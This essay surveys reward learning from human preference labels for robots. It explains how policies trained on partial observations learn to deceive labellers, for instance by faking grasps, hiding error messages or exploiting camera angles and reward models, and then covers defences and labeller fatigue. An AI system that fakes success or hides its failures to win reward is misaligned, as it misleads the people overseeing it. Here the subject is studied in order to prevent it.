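People can usually judge from video whether a robot finished a simple task. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), robotics engineers watched 60 recordings of simulated tasks, and their verdicts matched the simulator's result in 59. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), only 19 of 326 online participants disagreed with the researchers about which attempts had succeeded, although the participants saw the researchers' verdicts during the study and their pay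 depended on them.

These figures can't be applied to a robot that trains on people's answers. If one attempt in 60 fools the viewer, the error is small in a fixed set of recordings. But if such attempts earn the same reward as a success and are easier to produce, training will make them more common.

### From what happened to what the labeller believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does when labellers see only part of what happened. Their theory has the following steps:

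1. The robot makes an attempt $s$, which has a true return $G(s)$.
2. The labeller sees an observation $O(s)$, such as a video. Different attempts can produce the same video.
3. The labeller forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which gives a probability to each attempt $s'$ that might have produced the video.
4. The labeller judges the video by the average return of these possible attempts, weighted by their probabilities:

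$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

5. The labeller compares two videos as in the Bradley–Terry model, but with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$.

The usual training program doesn't account for steps 2 to 4. With enough labels it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to an added constant, and treats it as the true return. It therefore ranks policies by their average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, and the policy it ranks highest may not have the highest average true return, $J$.

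The labeller can err in two directions. The *overestimation error* is how much better an attempt looks than it is, and the *underestimation error* is how much worse it looks:

$$E^+(s)=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)) \qquad E^-(s)=\max(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A bar over either symbol means its average over all the attempts a policy makes. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two ways in which a policy can be worse than a reference policy, such as the truly best one:

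- In *deceptive inflation*, the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also looks better.
- In *overjustification*, the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but is actually worse. Typically, it has paid too much to make its good work visible.

They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, and the truly best one doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best shows at least one of these failures. The proof is short. For any attempt, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the apparent return minus the true return. The same holds for the averages, so for the best-looking policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ and the truly best policy $\pi^*$,

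$$\begin{aligned}&\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}})-\bar E^+(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\bar E^-(\pi^*)-\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]\\&\quad=\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}})-J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]>0\end{aligned}$$

At least one bracket on the first line must be positive. If the first bracket is positive, the policy shows deceptive inflation, and if the second is positive, it shows overjustification.

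The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same video, that there are unlimited labels, and that training finds the policy with the highest learned return. It also assumes a single labeller with fixed values, who weighs the possibilities as in step 4 and whose beliefs depend only on the video. Real people don't calculate expected returns, and Lang and colleagues call the assumption that they do optimistic. They expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. The theorem sorts failures into two kinds, but it doesn't predict how often they occur or how much damage they do.

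### A robot that fakes its grasp

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. When the robot tries to grasp an object, it succeeds 60% of the time, and its failures are obvious. It can also fake a grasp, which always looks exactly like a real one. Labellers who see a hand apparently holding an object think there is a 90% chance the grasp is real.

Each apparent grasp therefore appears to be worth 0.9. Faking produces one every time, so its average apparent return is 0.9, while trying produces one 60% of the time and averages 0.54. The true averages are 0 for faking and 0.6 for trying, but a robot trained on these labels will learn to fake.

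This is deceptive inflation, because labellers overestimate every fake by 0.9. It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, which is evidently broader than the name suggests. Labellers underestimate each real grasp by 0.1, and a robot that only fakes has no real grasps for them to underestimate.

Faking a grasp looks better than trying as long as labellers give apparent grasps any credit, because faking produces more of them. Even if labellers were more suspicious and believed only 20% of apparent grasps, faking would have an apparent value of 0.2 and trying 0.12.

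Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if labellers knew exactly which policy had made each recording and reasoned perfectly about it, because they would then know that a robot that always fakes deserves no credit. The researchers call this case unrealistic.

### A robot that goes out of its way to show its work

Now suppose the robot can't fake a grasp, but the labellers don't know this and are as doubtful as before. After a successful grasp, the robot can turn the object towards the camera, which removes all doubt. The extra time and wear reduce the value of the grasp by 0.05, so a displayed grasp is worth 0.95, and the labellers value it at 0.95 too.

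| Policy | True average return | Apparent average return | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake a grasp | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Try to grasp | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Try, then display any success | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |

When the robot cannot fake success, displaying looks best, so it learns to display after every success. It gives up 0.03 per attempt to prove that it succeeded, when it had succeeded already. This is overjustification without deception. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

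A team might gladly accept this tradeoff. If faking is possible again and labellers believe fewer than 57% of undisplayed grasps, trying the grasp and displaying it looks better than faking it. Labellers' suspicion did not help on its own, but it works when a robot that did grasp the object can prove it.

### What happens if the program knows about the doubt

A program could take the labellers' beliefs into account. Suppose it knows that they believe 90% of apparent grasps, and it wants to find the value of a real grasp, $r$, and of a fake, $f$, compared with a visible failure. With enough labels, it learns that an apparent grasp looks worth 0.9. That gives it one equation with two unknowns:

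$$0.9\,r+0.1\,f=0.9$$

The true values, $r=1$ and $f=0$, fit this equation, but so do $r=0.9$ and $f=0.9$, which would describe labellers who don't mind whether the robot holds the object or only seems to. The robot should try to grasp the object if the first pair is right, and fake the grasp if the second is. More labels of the same kind would only determine the 0.9 on the right more precisely.

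Lang and colleagues call this the *ambiguity*. They prove that even unlimited labels and perfect knowledge of the labellers' beliefs determine the return only up to

$$\tilde G = G+G'+c \qquad\text{where}\qquad \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\,G'(s)=0 \;\text{ for every video } o$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $G'$ can be any change to the returns that some set of rewards could produce and whose expected value under the labeller's beliefs is zero for every video. In the example, one such change lowers the value of a real grasp by 0.1 and raises that of a fake by 0.9.

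Other recordings can resolve the ambiguity if they provide the missing equation. Given the penalty for displaying a grasp, the program can use labels on displayed grasps to work out the value of a real grasp, and from that the value of a fake one.

Another way is to assume more about what people value. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features instead of whole sequences of events, because nobody imagines every possible sequence. Suppose the only feature that matters is whether the robot holds the object. If labellers who see an apparent grasp believe with strength 0.9 that the robot holds the object, and their labels imply a value of 0.9, then holding the object must be worth 1. A fake grasp lacks this feature, so it is worth 0.

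This works only if the reward model can detect whether the hand is empty, for instance from the simulator or a touch sensor. A reward model that receives only the labeller's video has to give the real grasp and the fake one the same score. The study is purely theoretical, and Lang and Forré point out that nobody has a complete list of the features people use. They suggest using large pretrained models to approximate people's beliefs, but haven't tried it.

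The estimate of labellers' beliefs doesn't need to be exact. If the program were set to treat labellers as believing 80% of apparent grasps when they really believe 90%, it would put the value of holding the object at 1.125 instead of 1. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors about the labeller's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns.

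They also tried belief modelling in very small experiments on software rather than robots. An AI agent installs one package and then decides whether and how to install a second, while a simulated labeller sees only the log. In one task, the agent can hide error messages. In the other, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which the labeller dislikes.

| Task and chance of success | What the labeller believes when the log is silent | Ordinary training | Training that models the belief |
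|---|---|---|---|
| Errors can be hidden, 50% | 50% chance of a hidden error | Installs and hides errors | Installs and hides errors |
| Errors can be hidden, 10% | 90% chance of a hidden error | Installs openly | Skips the installation (best) |
| Success is silent, 50% | 90% chance of success | Skips the installation | Installs silently (best) |
| Success is silent, 50% | 10% chance of success | Installs with a long log | Installs silently (best) |

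Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that modelled the labeller's belief found it in three of four cases. In one of those three (the second row), the theory had predicted that ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. The program learned from the exact probability of each answer for all 28 possible pairs, so its data contained no noise. These results confirm the calculations, but they don't show that anyone can model real labellers' beliefs well enough.

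### Success can improve while fakes spread

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a real robot arm had to open the middle one of several drawers. A reward model, Robometer, judged eight frames from each attempt and often gave a high score when the robot opened the upper drawer instead. The result is useful here, although the judge was not a person and the failure was in plain view. The policies were trained in simulation and then run on the arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

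| Training | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Reward model's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Judged only by the success rate, the reward model would have seemed to be working. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Most early failures barely moved any drawer and scored very low, so opening either drawer improved the score.

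By the same rule, fakes can spread even if labellers usually recognise them. Suppose 20% of attempts are real grasps, 10% are fakes and 70% are visible failures, and a better camera angle has lowered the score of a fake to 0.6, compared with 1 for a real grasp and 0 for a visible failure. Cautious training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by $e$ to the power of its score, then rescales the frequencies to total 100%. Real grasps rise to 38% and fakes to 13%. If training gives the scores five times as much weight, fakes drop to 6%, because real grasps then make up nearly all attempts.

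Before training the policy, a team can test for this with recordings that look like successes but that the simulator or a person on the spot identified as failures. If these win more than half of their comparisons with ordinary recordings from the same policy, training will probably make such failures more common.

### More cameras

A single camera can't show how far away the hand is. A second camera's line of sight crosses the first at the object, so a hand that covers the object in both views must be close to it. This prevents the 2017 trick, in which the robot appeared to grasp an object by holding its hand between the object and the camera, but it doesn't show whether the fingers are gripping firmly.

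In simulation, extra views are easy to produce because a program can replay the same trajectory from any angle. It could also choose a different angle for each recording, so that no one spot is hidden in all of them. On a real robot, each view needs its own camera. Labellers also need time to watch the extra videos, so it may be better to show the second view only at key moments such as the grasp.

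There is little evidence on how much extra views help people judge robot arms. De Heuvel and colleagues found that people often changed their answers about a wheeled robot between an overhead view and a bystander's view, but that doesn't show which view led to better labels. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) tested a reward model on recordings of an arm handling cups. The model's estimates of progress had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the intended order using either a fixed camera or a wrist camera, and 0.87 using the average of the two. The clips came from demonstrations, not from policies that had learned to exploit a camera, so there were few fakes for a second view to expose.

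An extra view can also mislead. A wrist camera can show the fingers closing without showing where the object ends up. In one prompt, *RoboWorld* (2026) instructs a model that judges robot videos to decide on success from two fixed cameras and to use the wrist camera only to spot errors in the video, such as an object that vanishes.

### Watching the robot in person

Someone standing beside the robot can look from several sides, hear the motors and check the object afterwards. In *RoboArena* (Atreya et al.), evaluators judged the robots in person. Each judgment made this way requires robot time, which is practical for ranking a few finished policies but would be slow for training a reward model.

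Few studies directly compare live viewing with video. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025) had ten people watch a robot arm move a board-game piece with different speeds and pauses, both live and on video. Some of these differences affected how lifelike or intelligent the arm seemed live, but on video none had a significant effect on these general impressions. The researchers conclude that physical presence strengthens such impressions.

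That conclusion needs more evidence. The study used six variations of the movement and seven ratings, so there were 42 possible tests for each way of viewing. About two of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and the study reports two for live viewing and one for video. It also measured impressions of character, not whether people could tell what the robot had done.

Video may lose less when the important events are easy to record. In *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), 100 people online watched videos of a robot making small talk, and their written complaints resembled those of people who had talked to it in person. But a conversation is mostly sound and timing, which video records, so this result is weak evidence that people can judge a grip from video when they can't see it.

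### Sensor readings on the screen

A sensor can record much of what a camera misses. The simplest way to show labellers this data is a short statement such as "object in gripper: yes", since many wouldn't know how to interpret a chart of force over time. A team should still check whether the display makes labellers give more weight to whatever it shows, as the charts in FARPLS might.

The reward model needs the sensor reading as well. Suppose labellers can see it and always recognise a fake, but the reward model has only the video. Real and fake grasps look the same on video, so if half of the apparent grasps are fakes, the model will give each one a score of about 0.5. Faking then earns 0.5 on average and trying earns 0.3, so the robot still learns to fake, even though every label is correct.

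If a sensor can detect an event the video does not show, people may not need to label it. A program can use the sensor to check whether the robot is holding the object, leaving labellers to judge how well the robot handled it. But a robot can learn to exploit a sensor too. A sensor that detects only fingertip pressure might register a grasp when the hand is pressing on the table.

Sometimes a photograph of the result can replace a force reading. *OSMO* (2025) describes a robot that wipes a whiteboard using a glove with touch sensors. Policies that didn't use the touch data often pressed too weakly or unevenly, or lost their grip on the sponge. The researchers measured success by comparing images of the marker pattern before and after wiping, and the policy with touch data removed 72% of the pattern. A labeller with both images could tell, without a force reading, that the robot hadn't pressed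 hard enough. This works only if the force leaves a visible mark, and a bruise inside a piece of fruit may not show until the next day.

### Checking a sample by hand

Nobody can inspect an object through an old recording, so a team has to plan physical checks before collecting data. After randomly chosen attempts, a person stops the robot and tugs at the object, weighs the contents of a cup or looks behind a shelf. The choice is random because people who check only suspicious attempts will miss failures that look like successes.

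If 10% of the apparent successes are fake, checking 30 of them has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are fake, a similar chance requires about 300 checks. Even when 60 checks find no fakes, the true rate could be as high as 5%. The results also apply only to the policy that made the recordings, so the checks have to be repeated after each new round of training, which can produce a new trick.

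The checks can also improve the reward model. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive labels from people who have seen everything with many cheap ones from people who have seen only part, but they haven't tested this. In the grasping example, labels from people who know that a grasp is fake would directly reveal the fake grasp's value, which no number of ordinary labels could do. The reward model again needs an input that distinguishes fake grasps from real ones.

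### Letting labellers say they can't tell

A "can't tell" answer is easy to add. *RoboGaze* (2026) does something similar when classifying errors in artificially generated robot videos. It has a separate category for contacts that are blocked from view and unclear, so they don't count as one object passing through another. Labelling instructions could likewise distinguish a failed grasp from one hidden by the hand.

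A "can't tell" answer captures only the doubts that labellers are aware of. Labellers who are 90% sure that a grasp is real will mostly choose that trajectory, and the people who judged the robot hand in 2017 presumably thought they could tell whether it was grasping the object. A low rate of "can't tell" answers is therefore weak evidence that the recordings show enough to judge by.

How the team handles these answers also matters. If it discards them, the reward model estimates the value of the unclear recordings from similar-looking ones, which may well be real successes. If it counts them as failures, training encourages the robot to make its work visible, with a small downside. The most useful response is to show the labeller another view or the sensor log and ask again. If the result is still unclear, the team can have the robot repeat the attempt while someone watches in person.

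## Fatigue, and how to ask fewer and easier questions

Labellers have to watch several hundred pairs of videos closely. Even when the videos show everything that matters, labellers who get tired or bored may start to put in less effort. Nobody seems to have measured how much this damages robot labels, but a team can check its own data for signs of it. The team can also choose more informative pairs, so that people have fewer to judge.

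### How fatigue could show in the labels

| What a tired labeller may do | Effect on the reward model | What to look for late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at random more often | The gaps between returns shrink | More changed answers on repeated pairs, and more disagreement with other people even on easy pairs |
| Judge by one easy feature, such as which robot finishes first | That feature gets too much weight | The feature predicts the answers better than it did earlier |
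| Pick the same side when in doubt | The gaps shrink, if the program places the videos at random | The share of left-hand answers moves away from 50% |
| Call more pairs a tie | Different attempts look equally good | More ties on pairs that rested people could tell apart |

Relying on one easy feature is the hardest habit to notice. Labellers who judge only by which robot finished first will rarely contradict themselves, because that is easy to see. They may even become more consistent while ignoring the fallen cans.

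A habit of picking one side is easier to find. Someone who picks the left-hand video without looking in 20% of pairs, and judges the rest properly, will choose it about 60% of the time. A team still needs about 200 answers for an 80% chance of detecting that, so it is more likely to find the habit in a whole group's late answers than in one person's.

### Tired or practised?

Labellers usually speed up during a session, which may mean that they have stopped watching closely or that they have learned what to look for. Lyu and colleagues found that the time per pair fell during their study, and they attribute this to learning. In the FARPLS group the time rose slightly at the end, perhaps because the last pairs were harder. Their program chose the order of the pairs, so the study can't separate the effect of a pair's position from the effect of its difficulty.

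People can give better answers as they speed up. In *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods*, Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008) gave people a random sequence of paired choices between public goods, private goods and sums of money. People became faster and more consistent as they went on.

To tell fatigue from learning, a team needs to measure answer quality at different points in the session. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling* describes one way to do this. The researchers gave people the same four choice tasks twice, in the same order, to test whether they chose more or less consistently the second time.

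To check for fatigue, it's better to repeat some pairs of robot videos within the first part of the session and others within the last part than to show the same pair at the start and again at the end. If the labeller's answer changes between the start and the end, you can't tell which of the two was careless. Suppose the labeller errs at random on 6% of pairs early on and 25% later. The two answers to a pair will agree 89% of the time if both come from the first part, 63% if both come from the last, and 72% if one comes from each.

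Another method uses all the labels. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, tested surveys for fatigue by letting the amount of random error differ between positions. For two trajectories with returns $G_1$ and $G_2$, their model becomes

$$P_t(1 \succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_t (G_1-G_2)}}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is 1 for the first position and free to vary at later positions $t$. A falling $\alpha_t$ means that answers are getting more random, and a rising one suggests learning. If the error rate on a pair goes from 6% to 25%, $\alpha_t$ has dropped to 0.4. Robot projects could estimate one value for every 20 or 50 pairs, provided that each labeller sees the pairs in a different random order. Otherwise a run of difficult pairs near the end will look like fatigue.

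This model changes the size of all the gaps together, so it can't detect labellers who switch to a single easy feature. Hess and colleagues therefore also fitted separate weights for each position. But they point out that people who concentrate on fewer attributes late in a survey may have learned what matters to them, or may be tired. One could ask the same people to judge some of the late pairs again on another day. If the neglected features regain their weight, fatigue is the more likely explanation.

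### How strong the evidence is

Some of Lyu and colleagues' participants complained of boredom and exhaustion while labeling robot trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blamed fatigue when their training in regret didn't carry over to a new game. But complaints are evidence of how people feel, and the quality of their labels may not drop.

Lyu and colleagues collected data that could help show whether judgments get worse during a session, because each person judged a repeated pair at ten points in it. But they report consistency as one score for the whole session. The plain-screen group's score of 0.79 could mean that people were equally careless throughout, or that they began well and ended badly. Comparing the two halves of the session would probably not settle which, because the 21 people in each group judged only 105 repeats per half, and it would take about 250 to reliably detect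 a drop of ten percentage points. No published robot study seems to report accuracy by position in the session.

Research on other kinds of labelling sometimes assumes the effect of fatigue instead of measuring it. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) built a program that assigns questions to annotators according to their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. The program reduced errors in tests with simulated annotators, but Mortágua had programmed fatigue to lower their performance by 2% or 4%.

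The best measurements of fatigue come from surveys in which people make a series of choices, for example between travel routes with different times and costs. Much of the worry about it goes back to Bradley and Daly, who found in 1994 that answers became more random as people went on. Hess, Daly and colleagues later checked whether this was typical. The table shows some of the earlier results they reviewed.

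| Choices per person | What happened to random error |
|---|---|
| 4 | Lower at the fourth choice than at the first |
| 8 | No clear change |
| 12 | Higher in the second half |
| Up to 16 (Bradley and Daly) | Rose during the survey |
| 16, with five options each | Learning dominated for the first ten choices |
| 16, in another survey | Highest in the middle, lowest at the last choice |
| 96 | Fell at first, then rose |

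Hess and colleagues then analysed several surveys of their own, in which each person made up to 16 choices in a random order. Random error did not clearly increase in any of them as the survey went on, and letting it vary with a question's position had little effect on the estimated preferences. People's general leaning towards one option, regardless of what it offered, mostly weakened, whereas one would expect it to strengthen if they were falling back on habit. The weights they gave to different attributes did change, and the researchers think people may have been discovering what they wanted.

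Other studies also point to learning. Kingsley and Brown (2010), in *Preference uncertainty, preference learning, and paired comparison*, found that random error fell significantly as people worked through paired choices, and suggested that people get better at telling items apart. Kingsley (2006), in *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments*, describes the same trend. Kingsley also wrote the 2008 study with Brown, so the three papers aren't independent confirmations.

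There is also some evidence that answers get noisier as a survey goes on. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* found that random error grew towards the end of the survey, which the researchers interpreted as fatigue. Even so, asking many people five questions each gave less stable results than asking fewer people ten or fifteen. *Discrete choice experiments*, a guide for communication researchers, reports some evidence that random error and dropouts increase as surveys approach 20 or more choices. It adds that the first few answers may also be noisy, and that extra noise doesn't necessarily bias the results.

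These findings make it doubtful that labels get worse within the first 15 or 20 pairs, but they are much weaker evidence about the hundredth, because only one of the surveys above was anywhere near that long. Reading a short description is also different from watching two videos and looking for a can that falls over. The online setting may also matter, since many robot projects recruit their labellers online. Hess and colleagues cite a study in which people answering online gave worse answers as they went on, while people answering by mail did not.

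I would therefore expect labels to improve at first and to get worse eventually, but there's no good basis for saying when.

 It is safest for a project to measure this itself, using the methods above.

### What a late label is worth

Suppose that a labeller starts with an error rate of 6% and ends with one of 25%. (These figures are assumptions, not measurements.) If both answers to a pair are equally likely beforehand and the errors are random, a label with error rate $e$ carries

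$$I(e)=1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits of information. That is 0.67 bits at 6% and 0.19 bits at 25%, so a late label is worth less than a third of an early one. It takes about seven late labels to provide as much information as two early ones.

A team deciding when to stop also has to count the time it takes to get someone started. Suppose the instructions and practice take 15 minutes, and each block of 50 pairs takes another 10 minutes.

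| Block | Assumed error rate | Bits per label | Bits per minute in this block | Bits per minute so far, including the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.67 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.60 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.47 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.32 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.19 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The session should end when the next block would provide less information per minute than the average so far. Here that happens after the third block, because the fourth would add 1.6 bits per minute and the average is 1.9. At that point a new labeller, or the same one after a proper rest, would make better use of the time. If getting started took only 5 minutes, the session should end after the second block.

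The rule assumes that late errors are random. If tired labellers judge only by which robot finishes first, their late labels bias the reward model toward speed, and adding them can be worse than having no labels.

Late labels that are merely noisy are worth keeping because they still contain some information. The reward model should account for their higher error rate, which it can do through $\alpha_t$ in the earlier formula. Without that correction, mixing equal numbers of early and late labels on the same pair would reduce the pair's estimated gap from 2.75 to 1.70. This does little harm if it affects all pairs equally. But if everyone judges the pouring tasks last, the reward model will underestimate how much people care about good pouring.

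### Choosing pairs by information gain

A project can also get more from each answer by choosing its pairs well. Suppose a program assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that people mind delay more than fallen cans and the reverse. The table shows the probability that a labeller will choose the faster attempt under each hypothesis.

| Pair | If delay matters more | If fallen cans matter more | Information gain |
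|---|---|---|---|
| Fast with a fallen can, or slow without one | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| Two almost identical attempts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fast without a fallen can, or slow with one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

*Information gain* is the amount by which an answer should reduce the program's uncertainty about what people want. For a pair $Q$, an answer $q$ and possible feature weights $w$, it equals

$$I(w;q \mid Q)=H(q \mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w,Q)\big]$$

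where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how uncertain the labeller would be, averaged over the possible weights. A good pair is therefore one where the program can't predict the answer but the labeller finds it easy to give.

In the first row, the program predicts either answer with equal probability, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. The labeller's uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and the difference, 0.53 bits, is the expected information gain. In the second row, both uncertainties are 1 bit because the labeller is equally likely to choose either trajectory, so the expected gain is zero. In the third row, the labeller finds the choice easy, but the program can already predict the answer.

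*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method as an alternative to *volume removal*, which Sadigh and colleagues had used in 2017. Volume removal counts only the program's uncertainty, so it rates the first two pairs in the table equally. Bıyık and colleagues proved that even two copies of the same recording get the highest possible score. In practice, volume removal still worked because the search for the highest-scoring pair usually got stuck on a more useful one.

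In one example, a robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and the possible speeds range from 0 to 10 metres per second. Under volume removal, the robot tries to divide that range in half by asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. An accurate answer would rule out half the speeds, but nobody can see the difference between those two.

The first comparison of the methods used four simulated tasks and 100 simulated users. Information gain learned the rewards faster in all four tasks, and the users gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. Picking pairs at random led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did. Adding an "about equal" option reduced wrong answers further, and using the "about equal" answers instead of discarding them improved learning in three of the four tasks.

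They then tested it with people. Fifteen participants judged simulations of a car and of a machine that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve judged a real Fetch robot, which has an arm on a wheeled base. Before starting, participants ranked the features in order of importance, to encourage them to answer consistently. Everyone answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in a random order and without knowing which method had chosen them.

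People rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they were also significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart. At the end, they watched behaviour based on the rewards each method had learned, and significantly preferred the behaviour from information gain. This last comparison excluded the Fetch robot because computing its best trajectories would have taken too long.

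The study is good evidence that information gain beats volume removal, but the participants didn't try randomly chosen pairs, which many projects use. It also doesn't show that easier questions prevent fatigue, since 30 questions is a short session.

Bıyık and colleagues also worked out when a program should stop asking. They give each question a penalty, in bits, for the time and effort of answering it. The program should stop when even the best remaining question would provide less information than its penalty. Each answer leaves less for the next one to add, so no series of further questions would be worth asking either.

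Suppose a question is worth asking only if its expected gain exceeds 0.25 bits. The first pair in the table qualifies, with a gain of 0.53 bits. If the labeller then tires and reverses a fifth of the answers, the probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.74 and 0.26, and the gain falls to 0.17 bits, below the threshold. The proof assumes that people's accuracy stays the same, so the program should recalculate after a break or a change of labeller.

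### When an informative pair is hard for people

The information-gain formula doesn't measure directly how hard a pair is. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a choice is easy whenever the returns differ a lot. A labeller may find the same pair hard because several features differ at once, or because the important difference is a slight jolt. Bıyık and colleagues suggest adding a cost for pairs that are hard to interpret. Let $\Psi_j$ be the difference in feature $j$ between the two trajectories, and $i$ the feature with the largest difference. The cost is then

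$$c(Q)=\epsilon-|\Psi_i|+\max_{j\neq i}|\Psi_j|$$

where $\epsilon$ is a constant that the designers set. The cost is lowest when one feature differs much more than all the others, so the labeller has only one thing to judge. They tested this only with simulated users. A project also needs some pairs in which two features conflict.

The problem tends to get worse during a session. Once the program has learned that people mind fallen cans, it has to estimate how much they mind, and the pairs that reveal this are hard to choose between. The hardest questions may therefore come just as the labeller is getting tired. A team that sees more errors near the end can't attribute them to fatigue unless it has mixed in some randomly chosen pairs.

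A question that makes sense for the robot's learning can still seem arbitrary or misleading to the person answering it, as *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) notes. The researchers had the robot choose questions that also showed people what it had learned so far. In tests that included online surveys and in-person studies, these robots learned as quickly as robots using the best existing methods. Showing people what the robot has learned might also help with boredom, since some of the labellers Lyu and colleagues interviewed wanted to know whether the robot was improving.

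Choosing each pair takes computing time, and a labeller who has to wait between questions may lose concentration. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) addresses this by choosing a whole batch of pairs at once, which several people can then work through at the same time. However, no answer within a batch can influence the choice of the other pairs in it, so the project may need more answers in total. The pairs also have to be varied, or the batch will contain many versions of the same question.

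### Breaks, session length and sharing the work

Nobody has established the best length for a labelling session with robot videos. The calculation above gives 20 or 30 minutes, but this depends on the error rates it assumes. Very short sessions are wasteful because each new person needs instructions and their first answers tend to be noisy.

Breaks take little time, and a fixed schedule is probably better than waiting for signs of fatigue. FARPLS suggests a break when a labeller changes their answer on a repeated pair, and praises them when they don't. But even a labeller with an error rate of 25% would give the same answer twice 63% of the time, so most checks would lead to praise rather than a break. A project could test whether breaks help by giving them to a random half of its labellers and comparing how consistently the two groups answer repeated pairs just afterwards.

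Labellers also like to know how much is left. FARPLS shows progress in ten steps instead of showing the number of pairs, because its designers worried that a large number would overwhelm labellers.

Mixing easy pairs with hard ones gives labellers some relief. An easy pair might show one arm putting a can on the shelf and another that never moves. The reward model learns almost nothing from such a pair, but a wrong answer is a clear sign that the labeller isn't watching. If one pair in twenty is like this, the check takes at most 5% of the labelling time. It won't catch people who judge by one obvious feature, such as speed, so some of the check pairs should show a fast attempt that clearly failed and a slower one that succeeded.

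Splitting the work between several people shortens each session. For example, four people could judge 100 pairs each instead of one person judging 400. Each person should see the pairs in a different order, so that the same pairs don't always come last. They should also have some pairs in common, because otherwise a difference between two people's values could look like a difference between the recordings they saw. If the robot is meant to suit one user, the work can't be split, and choosing informative pairs matters more.

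Asking about several criteria each time someone watches a pair also saves viewing time, but each pair then takes more work. A project that does this should schedule breaks by time worked rather than by number of pairs labeled.

### Letting a model do the labelling

Language models and vision-language models, which handle both images and text, don't get tired. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to supply all the preference labels for training a simulated four-legged robot. The model compared trajectories separately on speed, stability and smoothness. On flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, the resulting policies matched or outperformed policies trained with expert-designed rewards.

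The main measure was how closely the robot kept to a commanded speed, which a program can calculate exactly, so the result doesn't show that a model can replace human judgment on matters of taste. Chen and colleagues also set the relative importance of the three criteria by hand, so the method didn't rely on the model to trade off speed against stability.

Models make other kinds of mistakes. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini judge robot videos, and answers to questions about them, both by scoring each one from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. In 20% of cases, the scores ranked two items in the opposite order from the comparison. The comparisons agreed better with human experts, so Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores to fit them. A much smaller model trained on the corrected data performed almost as well as GPT-5-mini on their tests. That makes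 labelling cheaper, but a model trained on another model's labels can also learn its mistakes.

Language models that act as judges can favour whichever option is shown first. A team can test for this by showing every pair in both orders and counting how often the answer changes. Chen and colleagues asked their model the same question several times and took the majority answer, which reduces random variation but not a steady bias, because the model will make the same mistake each time.

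A model also has no access to what the recording leaves out. A hand in front of an object can mislead it, as it misled people in 2017. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving the model numbers from the simulator, such as the robot's speed and height, instead of pictures. They note that a single image shows little about how a robot is moving.

The most promising way to divide the work is to have a model label the pairs with an obvious winner and save people's attention for the pairs that depend on their values, such as whether a faster delivery matters more than a fallen can. People should also judge a random sample of the pairs the model labelled, without seeing its labels, because the model can be wrong about which pairs are obvious.

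## Measuring label errors and deciding whether the labels are usable

A team has to decide if its labels, whether from people or a model, are good enough to train a robot. It has no correct answers to compare them with, so it can't count the mistakes directly. It can run the checks below, but each misses some failures.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair again | Careless or random answers | Any mistake the labeller makes twice |
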